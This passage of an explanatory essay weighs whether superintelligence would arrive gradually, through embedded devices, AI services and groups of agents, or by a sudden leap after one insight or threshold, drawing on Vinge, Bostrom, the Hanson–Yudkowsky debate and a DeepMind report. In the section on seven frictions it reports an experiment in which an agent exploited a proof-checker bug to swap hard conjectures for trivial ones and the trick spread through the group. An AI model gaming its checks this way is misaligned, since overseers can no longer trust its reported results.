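# Whether superintelligence will come gradually through embedded systems or by a sudden leap

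## What would count as a shortcut to superintelligence?

A shortcut to superintelligence is anything that would let AI skip most of the incremental path to a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best human minds, or large human organisations, across nearly all intellectual tasks. Writers have disagreed since the 1960s about how such a machine would come into being. Some expect a sudden leap, after a single decisive insight, or once software starts to improve itself, or with the help of machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. Others expect many small gains in devices, networks, companies and public institutions, so that nobody could name the day on which machine intelligence passed human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", allowed for a mixture of the two. His *Technological Singularity* (1993)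 describes computer networks so widespread that human artefacts as a whole might seem to wake up suddenly.

In some fields that path has already taken AI past human ability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among other feats that AI systems have proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time, and have found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. They still often fail at messier work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on a test that resembles ordinary office procedures, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026).

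### Superintelligence and AGI

Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one brain at some tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

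Genewein and colleagues instead compare superintelligence with a large organisation. To qualify, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and it must finish perhaps ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that means beating 200,000 person-years of work in about a year. The hypothetical experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. The system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

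DeepMind's standard is much higher than Bostrom's. A machine that comfortably beat every individual scientist, lawyer and negotiator would meet Bostrom's 1998 definition but might still do worse than a whole research field. The same series of events could therefore be an abrupt arrival by his standard and a slow one by DeepMind's.

Vinge distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. He would call a human-quality mind that ran a million times faster only "weakly" superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity would need more than speed, and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would reach any human insight. If he was right, faster chips alone would not be enough of a shortcut to superintelligence.

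The starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues set the standard at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at a well-educated adult and scores machines on ten areas of ability that psychologists use in testing people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory an especially weak area; newer models have since replaced both. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not very general, and recommends measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

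After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Even a single test can leave the question open. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the aim and rules of an unfamiliar environment, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Measuring the time from AGI to superintelligence requires first deciding which of those results counts and whether AGI has already arrived.

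Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models are already superhuman in many respects. A system's weak skills will keep it from qualifying as AGI until they catch up, and its strong skills will keep improving in the meantime.

### Hard and soft takeoff

A "takeoff" is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. In a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and has a beginning and end that people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it might be impossible to plan for rationally.

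Bostrom later proposed three classes of takeoff in his book *Superintelligence*. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the competing terms, describes a fast takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The classes reflect how much people could do in that time. A slow takeoff would let governments react and let engineers test each more powerful system before the next, while a fast one would leave the outcome to arrangements already in place. Bostrom also moved the endpoint of takeoff well beyond the best human brain, to "strong" superintelligence, which far exceeds the combined intellectual resources of present-day humanity.

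A workable convention is to call a takeoff hard if it takes hours to weeks and soft if it takes years to decades. Quite a few recent forecasts fall in between, with a takeoff of several months.

### Continuity, speed and impact

People who argue about takeoff often have three separate questions in mind: whether AI progress is continuous, whether it is fast, and whether the world changes as abruptly as the AI does.

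AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* counts an advance as a discontinuity if it pushes some measure of progress well above what one would expect from past progress. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years it would have taken to make the same gain at the earlier rate. Computer chess had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007.

An invented example shows that discontinuity has little to do with speed. Machines A and B both start with an ability score of 1. A doubles its score every month at a steady rate, improving by only about 2% a day. B improves by 10% a year, except for one day when it leaps by 60%. That leap is a discontinuity much like the one in chess, because it packs about five years of B's normal progress into a day. After two years, B's score is 1.9, while A's is nearly 17 million even though A never departed from its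 trend.

Actual AI progress looks more like A's, though slower. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it) grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down. Tenfold a year is only 0.6% a day, but it compounds to a thousandfold in three years. How much each tenfold increase improves AI systems' abilities is far less certain, and they allow for anything from linear to exponential growth in what the best systems can do.

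When a leap is measured by how many years of normal progress it equals, the same gain looks smaller on a steeper trend. In a technology that improves by 2% a year, a sudden tenfold gain equals about 116 years of progress. In effective compute, which grows tenfold a year, it equals one year. An absence of discontinuities in AI is therefore weaker evidence against large, sudden gains than it seems.

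If each improvement made the next come a little sooner, progress could become extremely fast without a break in the curve. AI Impacts accepts that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, although people living through it might find the difference hard to notice. The researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that doubled in eight years, then in four, two and one would therefore count as slow, even though it would end up growing 100% a year.

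"Slow" is a poor word for a smooth takeoff. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner than a sudden one, since AI would be helping with AI research all the way up, while a sudden takeoff implies that AI contributed little until near the end. Tom Davidson's January 2023 forecast, which the essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains, had no jump in it, but it allowed only about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Superintelligence would follow within another year. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project would outrun the rest of the world, but he has argued that AI could make the whole economy double within months.

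The remaining question is impact, which can be larger or smaller than an AI's abilities would suggest. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades, though they do not deny that the effects will be large. *Lab vs. Life* examines their view. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI that can meaningfully replace human researchers compressing decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Both could be right for a time if discoveries came faster than hospitals, courts and factories adopted them. Davidson's percentages also describe what AI is clever enough to do, though physical work such as mending a pipe would also require a body.

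The opposite case, in which AI might change the world a great deal without becoming more capable, gets less attention. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if the best systems stopped improving tomorrow, the computing cost of a fixed AI task would still fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

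### Three candidate shortcuts

Bostrom's book contains a simple equation that helps to sort the candidates. In the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* it runs:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

A system's rate of improvement equals optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (its resistance to improvement). Ten times the effort speeds progress up tenfold, and so does a tenfold drop in resistance. The equation is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything without values for both quantities, but it shows that a shortcut would have to increase optimisation power or reduce recalcitrance.

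A decisive insight would lower the resistance to improvement. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers have everything ready except one key idea. When they find it, a system that had seemed stuck suddenly advances.

Self-improvement would increase the effort going into making the system more capable. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement.

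Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely, and that could build copies of themselves. Its best-known advocate is the engineer Eric Drexler. It could serve as a shortcut by supplying vastly more computing hardware, or by letting an already very capable AI avoid the slow work of building factories. The second route requires much of the intelligence it is meant to produce. Genewein and colleagues also warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to rearrange matter at will with nanobots.

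### The gradual view

Others expect AI to spread gradually through embedded systems. In the narrow sense, an embedded system is a computer inside another object, such as the controller in a car's brakes or a washing machine. Vinge used this sense when he wrote of embedded systems in autonomous devices. In the wide sense, which matters more in 2026, AI is embedded when it is a working part of a product, firm or institution, such as the software that triages a hospital's scans or the agents that write a company's code. Drexler has pictured AI as a collection of separate services, in which specialised systems outdo people at one task after another before any single system can do everything.

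Gradualists have their strongest case when they concede that superintelligence is possible and may come soon, and argue from how technology normally improves. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) found only ten events in history that clearly delivered more than a century of earlier progress at once, along with 53 smaller or less certain ones. Genewein and colleagues interpret the research as showing that gains in AI efficiency have come mostly from many modest changes that add up, and less from rare breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Copying does not weaken the gradualist case much, because a new program that spreads to a million computers overnight usually replaces a slightly worse one already running on them.

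Easy gains also tend to be used up early. Bostrom suggested that a human-level machine might advance rapidly by reading the whole internet. A participant in the reading group asked why such a machine would not have read most of it before reaching human level. The objection turned out to be right, since developers trained their models on internet-scale text long before anyone spoke of an AGI era, and that supply is now nearly exhausted.

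None of this rules out a leap. Ten events are few, but they did occur, and AI Impacts treats the question as open. For instance, it would change its mind about a decisive insight if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

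## How could superintelligence arrive through embedded systems?

Superintelligence could arrive through embedded systems in the narrow sense if small connected devices together became intelligent. It could also arrive through them in the wide sense, if firms and institutions adopted so much AI that their combined ability exceeded anything people could do without it. Vinge developed the small-device version between 1993 and 2010 and never thought it had to happen slowly.

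### Vinge's Digital Gaia

In Vinge's 1993 essay, the sudden awakening begins when researchers who think they are only adjusting a few parameters set off an intellectual runaway. Networked embedded systems spread the runaway but don't start it. The essay separately lists the possibility that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up."

Vinge later gave the devices the main role, writing about a "Digital Gaia" in *Wired* magazine in January 2000. In *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), he defined it as an extreme abundance of networked sensors, processors and effectors (devices that act on their surroundings, such as motors), some free-standing and some inside people and everything people make. He thought it a credible path to superintelligence. In his 2005 talk, he had described an intermediate step in which every object would record what and where it was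 and exchange messages with its neighbours, so that the physical world would serve as its own database. He called embedded microcontrollers, the cheap processors inside appliances and machinery, an economic miracle, but warned that they were a single point of failure because an electromagnetic pulse could disable a great many of them at once.

*The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, includes an essay in which Vinge listed Digital Gaia as one of five scenarios that might combine. The others were superhuman AI in computers, interfaces that amplify human intelligence, biomedical improvement of the brain, and an internet so effective that humanity and its networks together counted as a superhuman being. He thought people could argue most about whether anything had happened in the internet scenario. He expected Digital Gaia to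 be harder to deny because everyday life would become so strange. He also thought its intelligence would be nothing like a person's.

In the same essay, Vinge considers a hard takeoff more likely than a soft one. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes the passage, in which a research group tries variants of its theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. Vinge offered thin evidence for this, mentioning the Slammer worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and the rise of early humans, who could change things far faster than other animals. In his 2005 talk, however, he described a soft takeoff through the network of small devices, which would give people time to plan and to get on good terms with the new minds. He had written in 1998 that a slow transition would be much safer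 and that he hoped for one.

Superintelligence could arrive through embedded systems either gradually or suddenly, because a network that grows steadily can still change abruptly. In a very large network whose links form at random, the largest connected cluster contains almost none of the nodes when they average 0.9 links each, but about 58% of them when they average 1.5. A connected network isn't necessarily intelligent, though, and the Digital Gaia scenario doesn't specify what the microprocessors would have to compute to become superintelligent.

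### The case for gradual change

Max More, a philosopher and futurist, replied to Vinge in 1998 that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He disputed that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within weeks at most. Vinge repeated both assumptions in his response.

More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he pointed out that people already have human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists haven't yet used theirs to produce anything smarter. He also argued that a very fast machine with human abilities would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that if it thought faster than one person, a community of researchers could keep up by dividing the work. That last argument is less convincing now, because developers can copy software. A laboratory with one human-level AI researcher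 can have a thousand as soon as it has enough chips, whereas training a thousand more human researchers takes years.

More's objection to the second assumption is stronger. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would mostly have to work at their pace. Even if it appeared abruptly, its effects would be continuous, unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology already existed. He cited the decades that businesses spent using computers before their productivity visibly improved. But these delays could shrink. He expected superintelligences to speed up the organisations around them, and as those organisations adopt more AI, a superintelligence has fewer slow partners to wait for. The wide sort of embedding could therefore start slowly and then accelerate.

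Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the same exchange, had stopped believing in a single transition point. He observed that forecasters had focused in turn on population, energy use, space travel and computer power, and had tended to choose each measure just before it levelled off. He thought more computing power wouldn't be enough. If engineers could model the intelligence of a small insect and then had machines with a million times the speed and memory, they would have "a lot of very fast insects". He expected periods of ever faster growth in many areas.

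Vinge answered that computing power deserved special attention because, unlike population growth or rockets, it might plausibly produce superhuman intelligence. So far both men have a point. Computing power has mattered more than the earlier measures, but only after researchers found ways to train large neural networks, the kind of design improvement Chislenko said would be needed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the singularity would be a period, not an event. *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007) reports that he described it as a gradual spread of certain kinds of computing through human society. He thought AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as someone was to accidentally build a Boeing 747 in the back yard. The comparison counts against Digital Gaia, since nobody designs thermostats and door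 locks to form a mind. It counts less against modern language models because, although they acquire skills that nobody specified, their developers are deliberately trying to make them generally capable.

In his article for Zorpette and Horgan's special report, Brooks expected machines to improve generation by generation under ordinary economic pressures, but he also thought AGI would need fundamental breakthroughs. He said it would require the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought getting there might take 10 years or 100. AI has since made enormous progress on object recognition and language, but robots still struggle with manual dexterity. Breakthroughs are compatible with a gradual arrival as long as no single one accounts for most of the progress.

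In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler describes how superintelligence might arrive gradually through separate AI services. One service might translate documents, a second design circuits and a third check the designs, each with a bounded task and limited time and computing power. Some services develop new ones. The collection has general capability when it can perform any task a customer asks for, even though nobody has built a single agent that pursues its own goals across every field. Capability grows service by service, but this growth could still be fast because the services also automate AI research.

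### How limited systems could add up

One program might predict chemical reactions better than any chemist, and another might find legal precedents better than any lawyer. If each can do nothing else, neither is generally intelligent. But several thousand such programs, one for each kind of task, could together outperform any single person at every kind of task, provided that something sends each task to the right program and combines the results.

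That coordinator might not have to be superhuman. In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined a mind whose decision-making part was no deeper than a person's but which drew on a vast number of lower-level processes. It would be like a human with extraordinarily good intuition, and more creative and competent overall than any human. But much of the difficulty moves into coordination, since somebody or something must still work out which tasks need doing and notice when two correct answers don't fit together.

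Beating a large organisation is harder. According to Genewein and colleagues, the collective intelligence of human organisations seems to depend mainly on working in parallel and on combining different specialisms. Software has advantages at the first of these, because an operator can start more copies within minutes and give them all the same accumulated experience. But adding members also adds coordination costs, and a simple invented model shows how quickly they can mount up. Suppose that each agent produces 100 units of work a day and that every pair of agents uses up one unit in keeping each other informed. A group of n agents then has:

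net output = 100n − n(n − 1)/2

A hundred agents produce 5,050 units, about half of what they could produce without communicating. Two hundred agents produce 100 units, the same as one agent alone, because 19,900 pairs of agents have to keep each other informed.

The larger group produces more when it is better organised. If the 200 agents form 20 teams of ten and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls to 1,090 and net output rises to 18,910 units. The model leaves out the information lost as it passes through the leaders. If communication instead uses only a tenth of a unit per pair, all 200 agents can talk to one another and still produce 18,010 units. Genewein and colleagues expect AI groups to have this advantage. Human organisations need deep hierarchies partly because people exchange information slowly, while an AI chief executive might be able to talk to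 every employee.

Work that has to happen in sequence also limits how much agents can speed up a project, however well they communicate. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if 5% of a project has to happen in sequence, 1,000 agents can finish it 19.6 times faster than one agent, and no number of agents can reach 20 times. This matters because DeepMind's standard of superintelligence requires a tenfold gain in speed over human experts working for ten years. If those experts spend more than one of the ten years waiting for experiments that nobody can hurry, a group of AI agents cannot be ten times faster unless it can do without some of the experiments.

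### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge himself suggested a reason why large networks might never become very intelligent. He asked what analysts would say in 2050 if not even human-level AI had arrived. The likeliest barrier, he thought, was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

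effectiveness = k × log₁₀(hardware)

Here k is a constant. Suppose hardware stands at 1,000 on some scale, so effectiveness is 3k. Doubling effectiveness to 6k requires hardware at 1 million, a thousandfold improvement. Doubling it again to 12k requires hardware at 1 trillion, a further millionfold improvement. If hardware doubles every two years, the first step takes about 20 years and the second about 40. The hardware needed for each doubling of effectiveness depends on where the scale starts, but every tenfold improvement in hardware adds k to effectiveness wherever it starts. Exponential growth in hardware therefore produces only linear growth in what software can do.

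Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that it had no definite meaning without a way to measure the effectiveness of software. The reasoning behind it applies especially well to Digital Gaia. He was thinking of the many small failures that overwhelm people trying to coordinate serious distributed computing, and a planet-wide network of devices would be more distributed than any other computer.

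He also suggested judging which future was coming by how programmers built systems. If they kept to strict, deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, he would bet on the singularity, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. By 2005 he was listing "training/teaching" among the forms that programming might take. The move to the trained systems that now dominate AI began roughly when he had suggested, in 2012, with AlexNet, a neural network that learned to classify photographs from examples.

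Murphy's Counterpoint still partly holds for those systems. Genewein and colleagues note that performance often follows approximate power laws as developers add computing power, data and model size. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in computing cuts the remaining error by about the same proportion, so steady gains need exponentially growing inputs. The inputs have grown that fast, though, and a modest fall in error can be enough for an agent to finish a job it would otherwise have failed halfway through. The Counterpoint now looks wrong as a ceiling on software, but it is still a good reason to doubt that connecting more processors would be enough without better methods of using them.

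### Superintelligence as a group of agents

A more recent idea, similar to Digital Gaia, is that superintelligence could arise from a large group of AI agents. Genewein and colleagues list this as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up models, new kinds of algorithm and AI that improves AI. They borrow the philosophers' idea of a "group agent", an organisation with beliefs and aims that may differ from those of its members. A fully automated corporation might be one. Engineers could design such a group, or it could emerge from the market for AI services, a possibility for which Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler.

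The group of agents might work like an economy, with prices and auctions directing them to the most valuable tasks. Chislenko proposed something similar in the 1990s under the name "Hypereconomy", in which independent agents would trade information about what things were worth. The group might instead be centralised, perhaps as millions of copies of a single base model. Vinge described a mixture in a short 1996 essay. Parts of a worldwide network would merge into a very large mind to work on a hard problem, then break up into smaller minds, some perhaps no bigger than a human mind.

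This route could be fast if the number of AI systems grows quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the population of AI systems could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, 1,000 human-level agents would become about 15.6 million in three years, even if no agent got cleverer. Each step would be an ordinary purchase of computing power or gain in efficiency, but the agents might together become more capable than any human organisation within a few years of the first AGI.

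It is uncertain whether a large group of similar agents becomes more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues find that the gains of present groups come more from parallel work than from specialisation, which is often superficial because each agent is the same general model with different instructions. Drexler, by contrast, envisages separate specialised systems. A group of identical models can search many possibilities at once, but its members are also likely to share the same blind spots. Researchers have begun to look for "multi-agent scaling laws", which would describe how performance changes with the size of the group. Early studies suggest that larger groups work faster but use more computation in total, and that how much speed they gain for the extra computation depends on how easily the task divides and how the group is organised.

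Some kinds of work are easy to divide among AI agents. AI systems have run tournaments in which agents propose and compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Software and mathematics also suit groups of agents, because a program can test many of the results automatically. Negotiating a merger or running a hospital offers fewer such checks, so a group of agents could be superhuman at easily tested work for years before it became superhuman at these tasks.

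### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow the passage from AGI to superintelligence, together with forces that might offset each of them.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Developers run short of good training data | Simulations, data that models generate, methods that learn from less |
| Resources | Investment, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, more efficient models |
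| Limits of neural networks | Present methods can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from raw data, large groups of agents |
| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure superhuman general ability fast enough | AI that helps to create and run tests |
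| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military rivalry |

Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each friction matters. Large groups of AI agents are probably best placed to overcome the one caused by research getting harder. The paper cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A company could put 20 times as many AI agents on research within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones, but it could not speed up their physical experiments in the same way.

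Running more copies of a model may do less to overcome the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, proposes that systems trained on human writing may remain confined to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a modern model would reason its way to general relativity if its training text contained only the science known before Newton. They think that a large enough group of models might still become superintelligent. But a million copies of the pre-Newtonian model would all start without calculus. People had no calculus either until some of them invented it. They were helped by centuries of observing the world, proposing ideas and testing them, which might also help the models.

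The evaluation problem could get worse as groups grow. In a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, which the DeepMind report describes, a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the same fast information sharing that makes a large group efficient. Some agents objected, tried to alert the conference organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others. A group whose members reward one another for false results could grow very large without becoming more intelligent.

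### Small devices or large models?

In 2004 IEEE Spectrum described the "sensor planet" of 2020 that Vinge had imagined for his novel *Rainbows End*, in which billions of wireless nodes connect countless pinhead-sized cameras, microphones and motion detectors. This has partly come true. Billions of connected devices now exist, and many have cameras and microphones, but machine intelligence did not come from them.

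Recent progress has come mainly from training very large models on very large amounts of data. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, or roughly a millionfold in total. In the 2008 special report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote that no program came close to concisely describing the gist of a picture, and they proposed the task as a test for machine consciousness. Ordinary chatbots now do this routinely, which shows how capable large trained models have become but is little evidence about whether they are conscious.

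The small processors contributed so little because, by a rough estimate, even billions of them have less computing power than one large AI data centre. If 20 billion microcontrollers each perform 100 million operations a second, together they perform 2 × 10¹⁸, about as many as 2,000 AI chips that each perform 10¹⁵. A large AI data centre contains hundreds of thousands of such chips. Phones would add far more computing power, because each one is many thousands of times more powerful than a microcontroller, but their connections are slow. Even inside a data centre, chips can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Training one model across a billion phones on mobile networks would make that waiting far worse.

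Embedded devices may come to run highly capable AI, but most new capabilities start in data centres. Developers train a large model there, then offer it through the internet or use it to train a smaller model that fits on a phone or in a car. The delay before a device can run the AI itself may be short. If the computing power needed for a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year, a task that needs 1,000 phones today would need only one in about five years, as long as that phone also has enough memory.

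Firms are adding AI to their work gradually, but many of their products depend on the same few models. If a training run produced an unusually large jump in capability, it would reach thousands of products at once through the systems already embedded in them. Vinge's 1993 essay described something similar.

When millions of people use an AI product, their requests and the system's best answers can also become training data for the next model, and Genewein and colleagues think this effect may be significant. If the abstraction barrier exists, physical devices could matter more than they have so far, because AI would have to form new concepts from raw sensor readings and test them against the world. Connected instruments around the world would help with that, though the learning itself might still take place in a data centre.

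## Could one insight or threshold produce a sudden leap?

A sudden leap to superintelligence could happen without AI that improves itself. Researchers might find the one idea that their systems lack, or make a modest change like the one that separated humans from apes. They might write the right program after computers have already become far more powerful than it requires. Or they might copy a human brain without understanding how it works.

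Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated most of these possibilities in blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a leap that would take weeks or hours. Hanson objected less to the speed than to the idea that one system would make the leap alone.

### One missing idea

The argument for a decisive insight goes roughly like this:

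1. Intelligence depends on a small number of general ideas, and researchers already have most of them.
2. A system that lacks one of these ideas can do very little, however good its other parts are.
3. Whoever supplies the last idea will therefore get a very large gain at once.

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He imagined creatures that evolve arithmetic piecemeal, first the ability to add five to things, then the ability to add six to odd numbers. With enough of these tricks, they could handle almost every sum they met and still lack general addition, a single rule that would replace all the tricks.

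Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse. Engelbart had the key ideas long before almost anyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming radically productive. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ideas, and that these small insights usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

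Hanson later compared minds to cities. Land around New York was worth about $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how the people there are organised, yet nobody expects a theorist to discover a formula that makes one city suddenly far better than the rest. Hanson thought that minds, like cities, have too many interdependent parts for anyone to redesign them all at once. But a mind can be complicated even if the program that produces it is simple. When developers train a neural network, a short learning procedure adjusts billions of connections to fit one another, without an engineer working out the details.

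Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI needs to know. Hanson defended Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If he was right, a team with a brilliant new design would still need an enormous amount of knowledge, which it would probably have to get from others. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. He suggested replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc could do little beyond some simple mathematics.

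Each man was partly right. Language models did need a huge amount of content, as Lenat expected, but they got it through a general learning method rather than from people typing in facts. The method also spread, and rival laboratories were soon using the transformer design that Google researchers published in 2017.

Hanson had predicted that sort of copying. He said chimpanzees couldn't acquire the innovations in early human brains because useful genes rarely cross between species, whereas people imitate one another all the time. Yudkowsky replied that a person can't install a better brain algorithm. Hanson said this was the key point and that Yudkowsky had yet to argue it clearly. He asked why an innovation discovered by one AI wouldn't soon spread to the others. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of the usual scenario, in which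 a small team with tiny resources finds a big innovation in AI architecture. That team could leap ahead of everyone only if such an innovation exists and competitors miss it for long enough.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more cautious case in 2025. In *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book, they allow that AI may need more insights like the ones behind AlexNet or AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered several board games with one algorithm. They also say current systems may "quietly cross some threshold" without any new insight. They expect researchers to overcome the remaining obstacles, partly because so many more people are now working on them. That is a good reason to expect progress but not much reason to expect a leap, since having more researchers also makes it more likely that someone will find a partial version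 of an insight first.

*Foom & Doom 1*, a recent defence of the older view, concedes that many AI safety researchers consider that view somewhere between extremely unlikely and already disproved. Its scenario involves a new kind of AI that would need very little further research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. A commenter replied that a new method would probably work first on a huge cluster of computers and still take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the range of human ability. The commenter added that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody with far more hardware would have a system that automated large parts of AI research.

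### Would a weaker version come first?

Christiano had already made a more general version of that argument in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. So the most powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in an online discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He accepted that there will be precursors, but argued that a precursor can contain nearly all of a technology and have almost none of its effect. For example, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as their first successful aeroplane. Similarly, nobody had published a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and attracted a tenth of its transactions.

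Yudkowsky's favourite example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Whether a pile of uranium and graphite sustains a reaction depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Suppose two piles each start with 1,000 fissions, one with a k of 0.9994 and the other with a k of 1.0006, a difference of only 0.12%. After 10,000 generations, the first is down to about two fissions per generation and the second is up to about 403,000.

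A reactor runs on feedback, so it is a closer analogy for self-improving AI, but thresholds can also matter without feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same.

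AI Impacts offers an economic reason to expect smoother progress in the things people care about. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might leap, but the value buyers got per dollar would rise much less. This argument works when people know roughly where the threshold is. It doesn't work if nobody knows which improvement will make an AI vastly more useful, because developers then can't direct extra spending towards it.

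Since 2018, companies have built large businesses on imperfect language models, which supports Christiano's view. His prediction that world output will double over four years before it doubles in one is still untested. Yudkowsky doubts it partly because he thinks regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI from having much economic effect until a system appears that can get around them.

### From apes to humans

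The strongest precedent for a leap in intelligence itself is human evolution:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have very similar designs, and only a few million years of evolution separate them.
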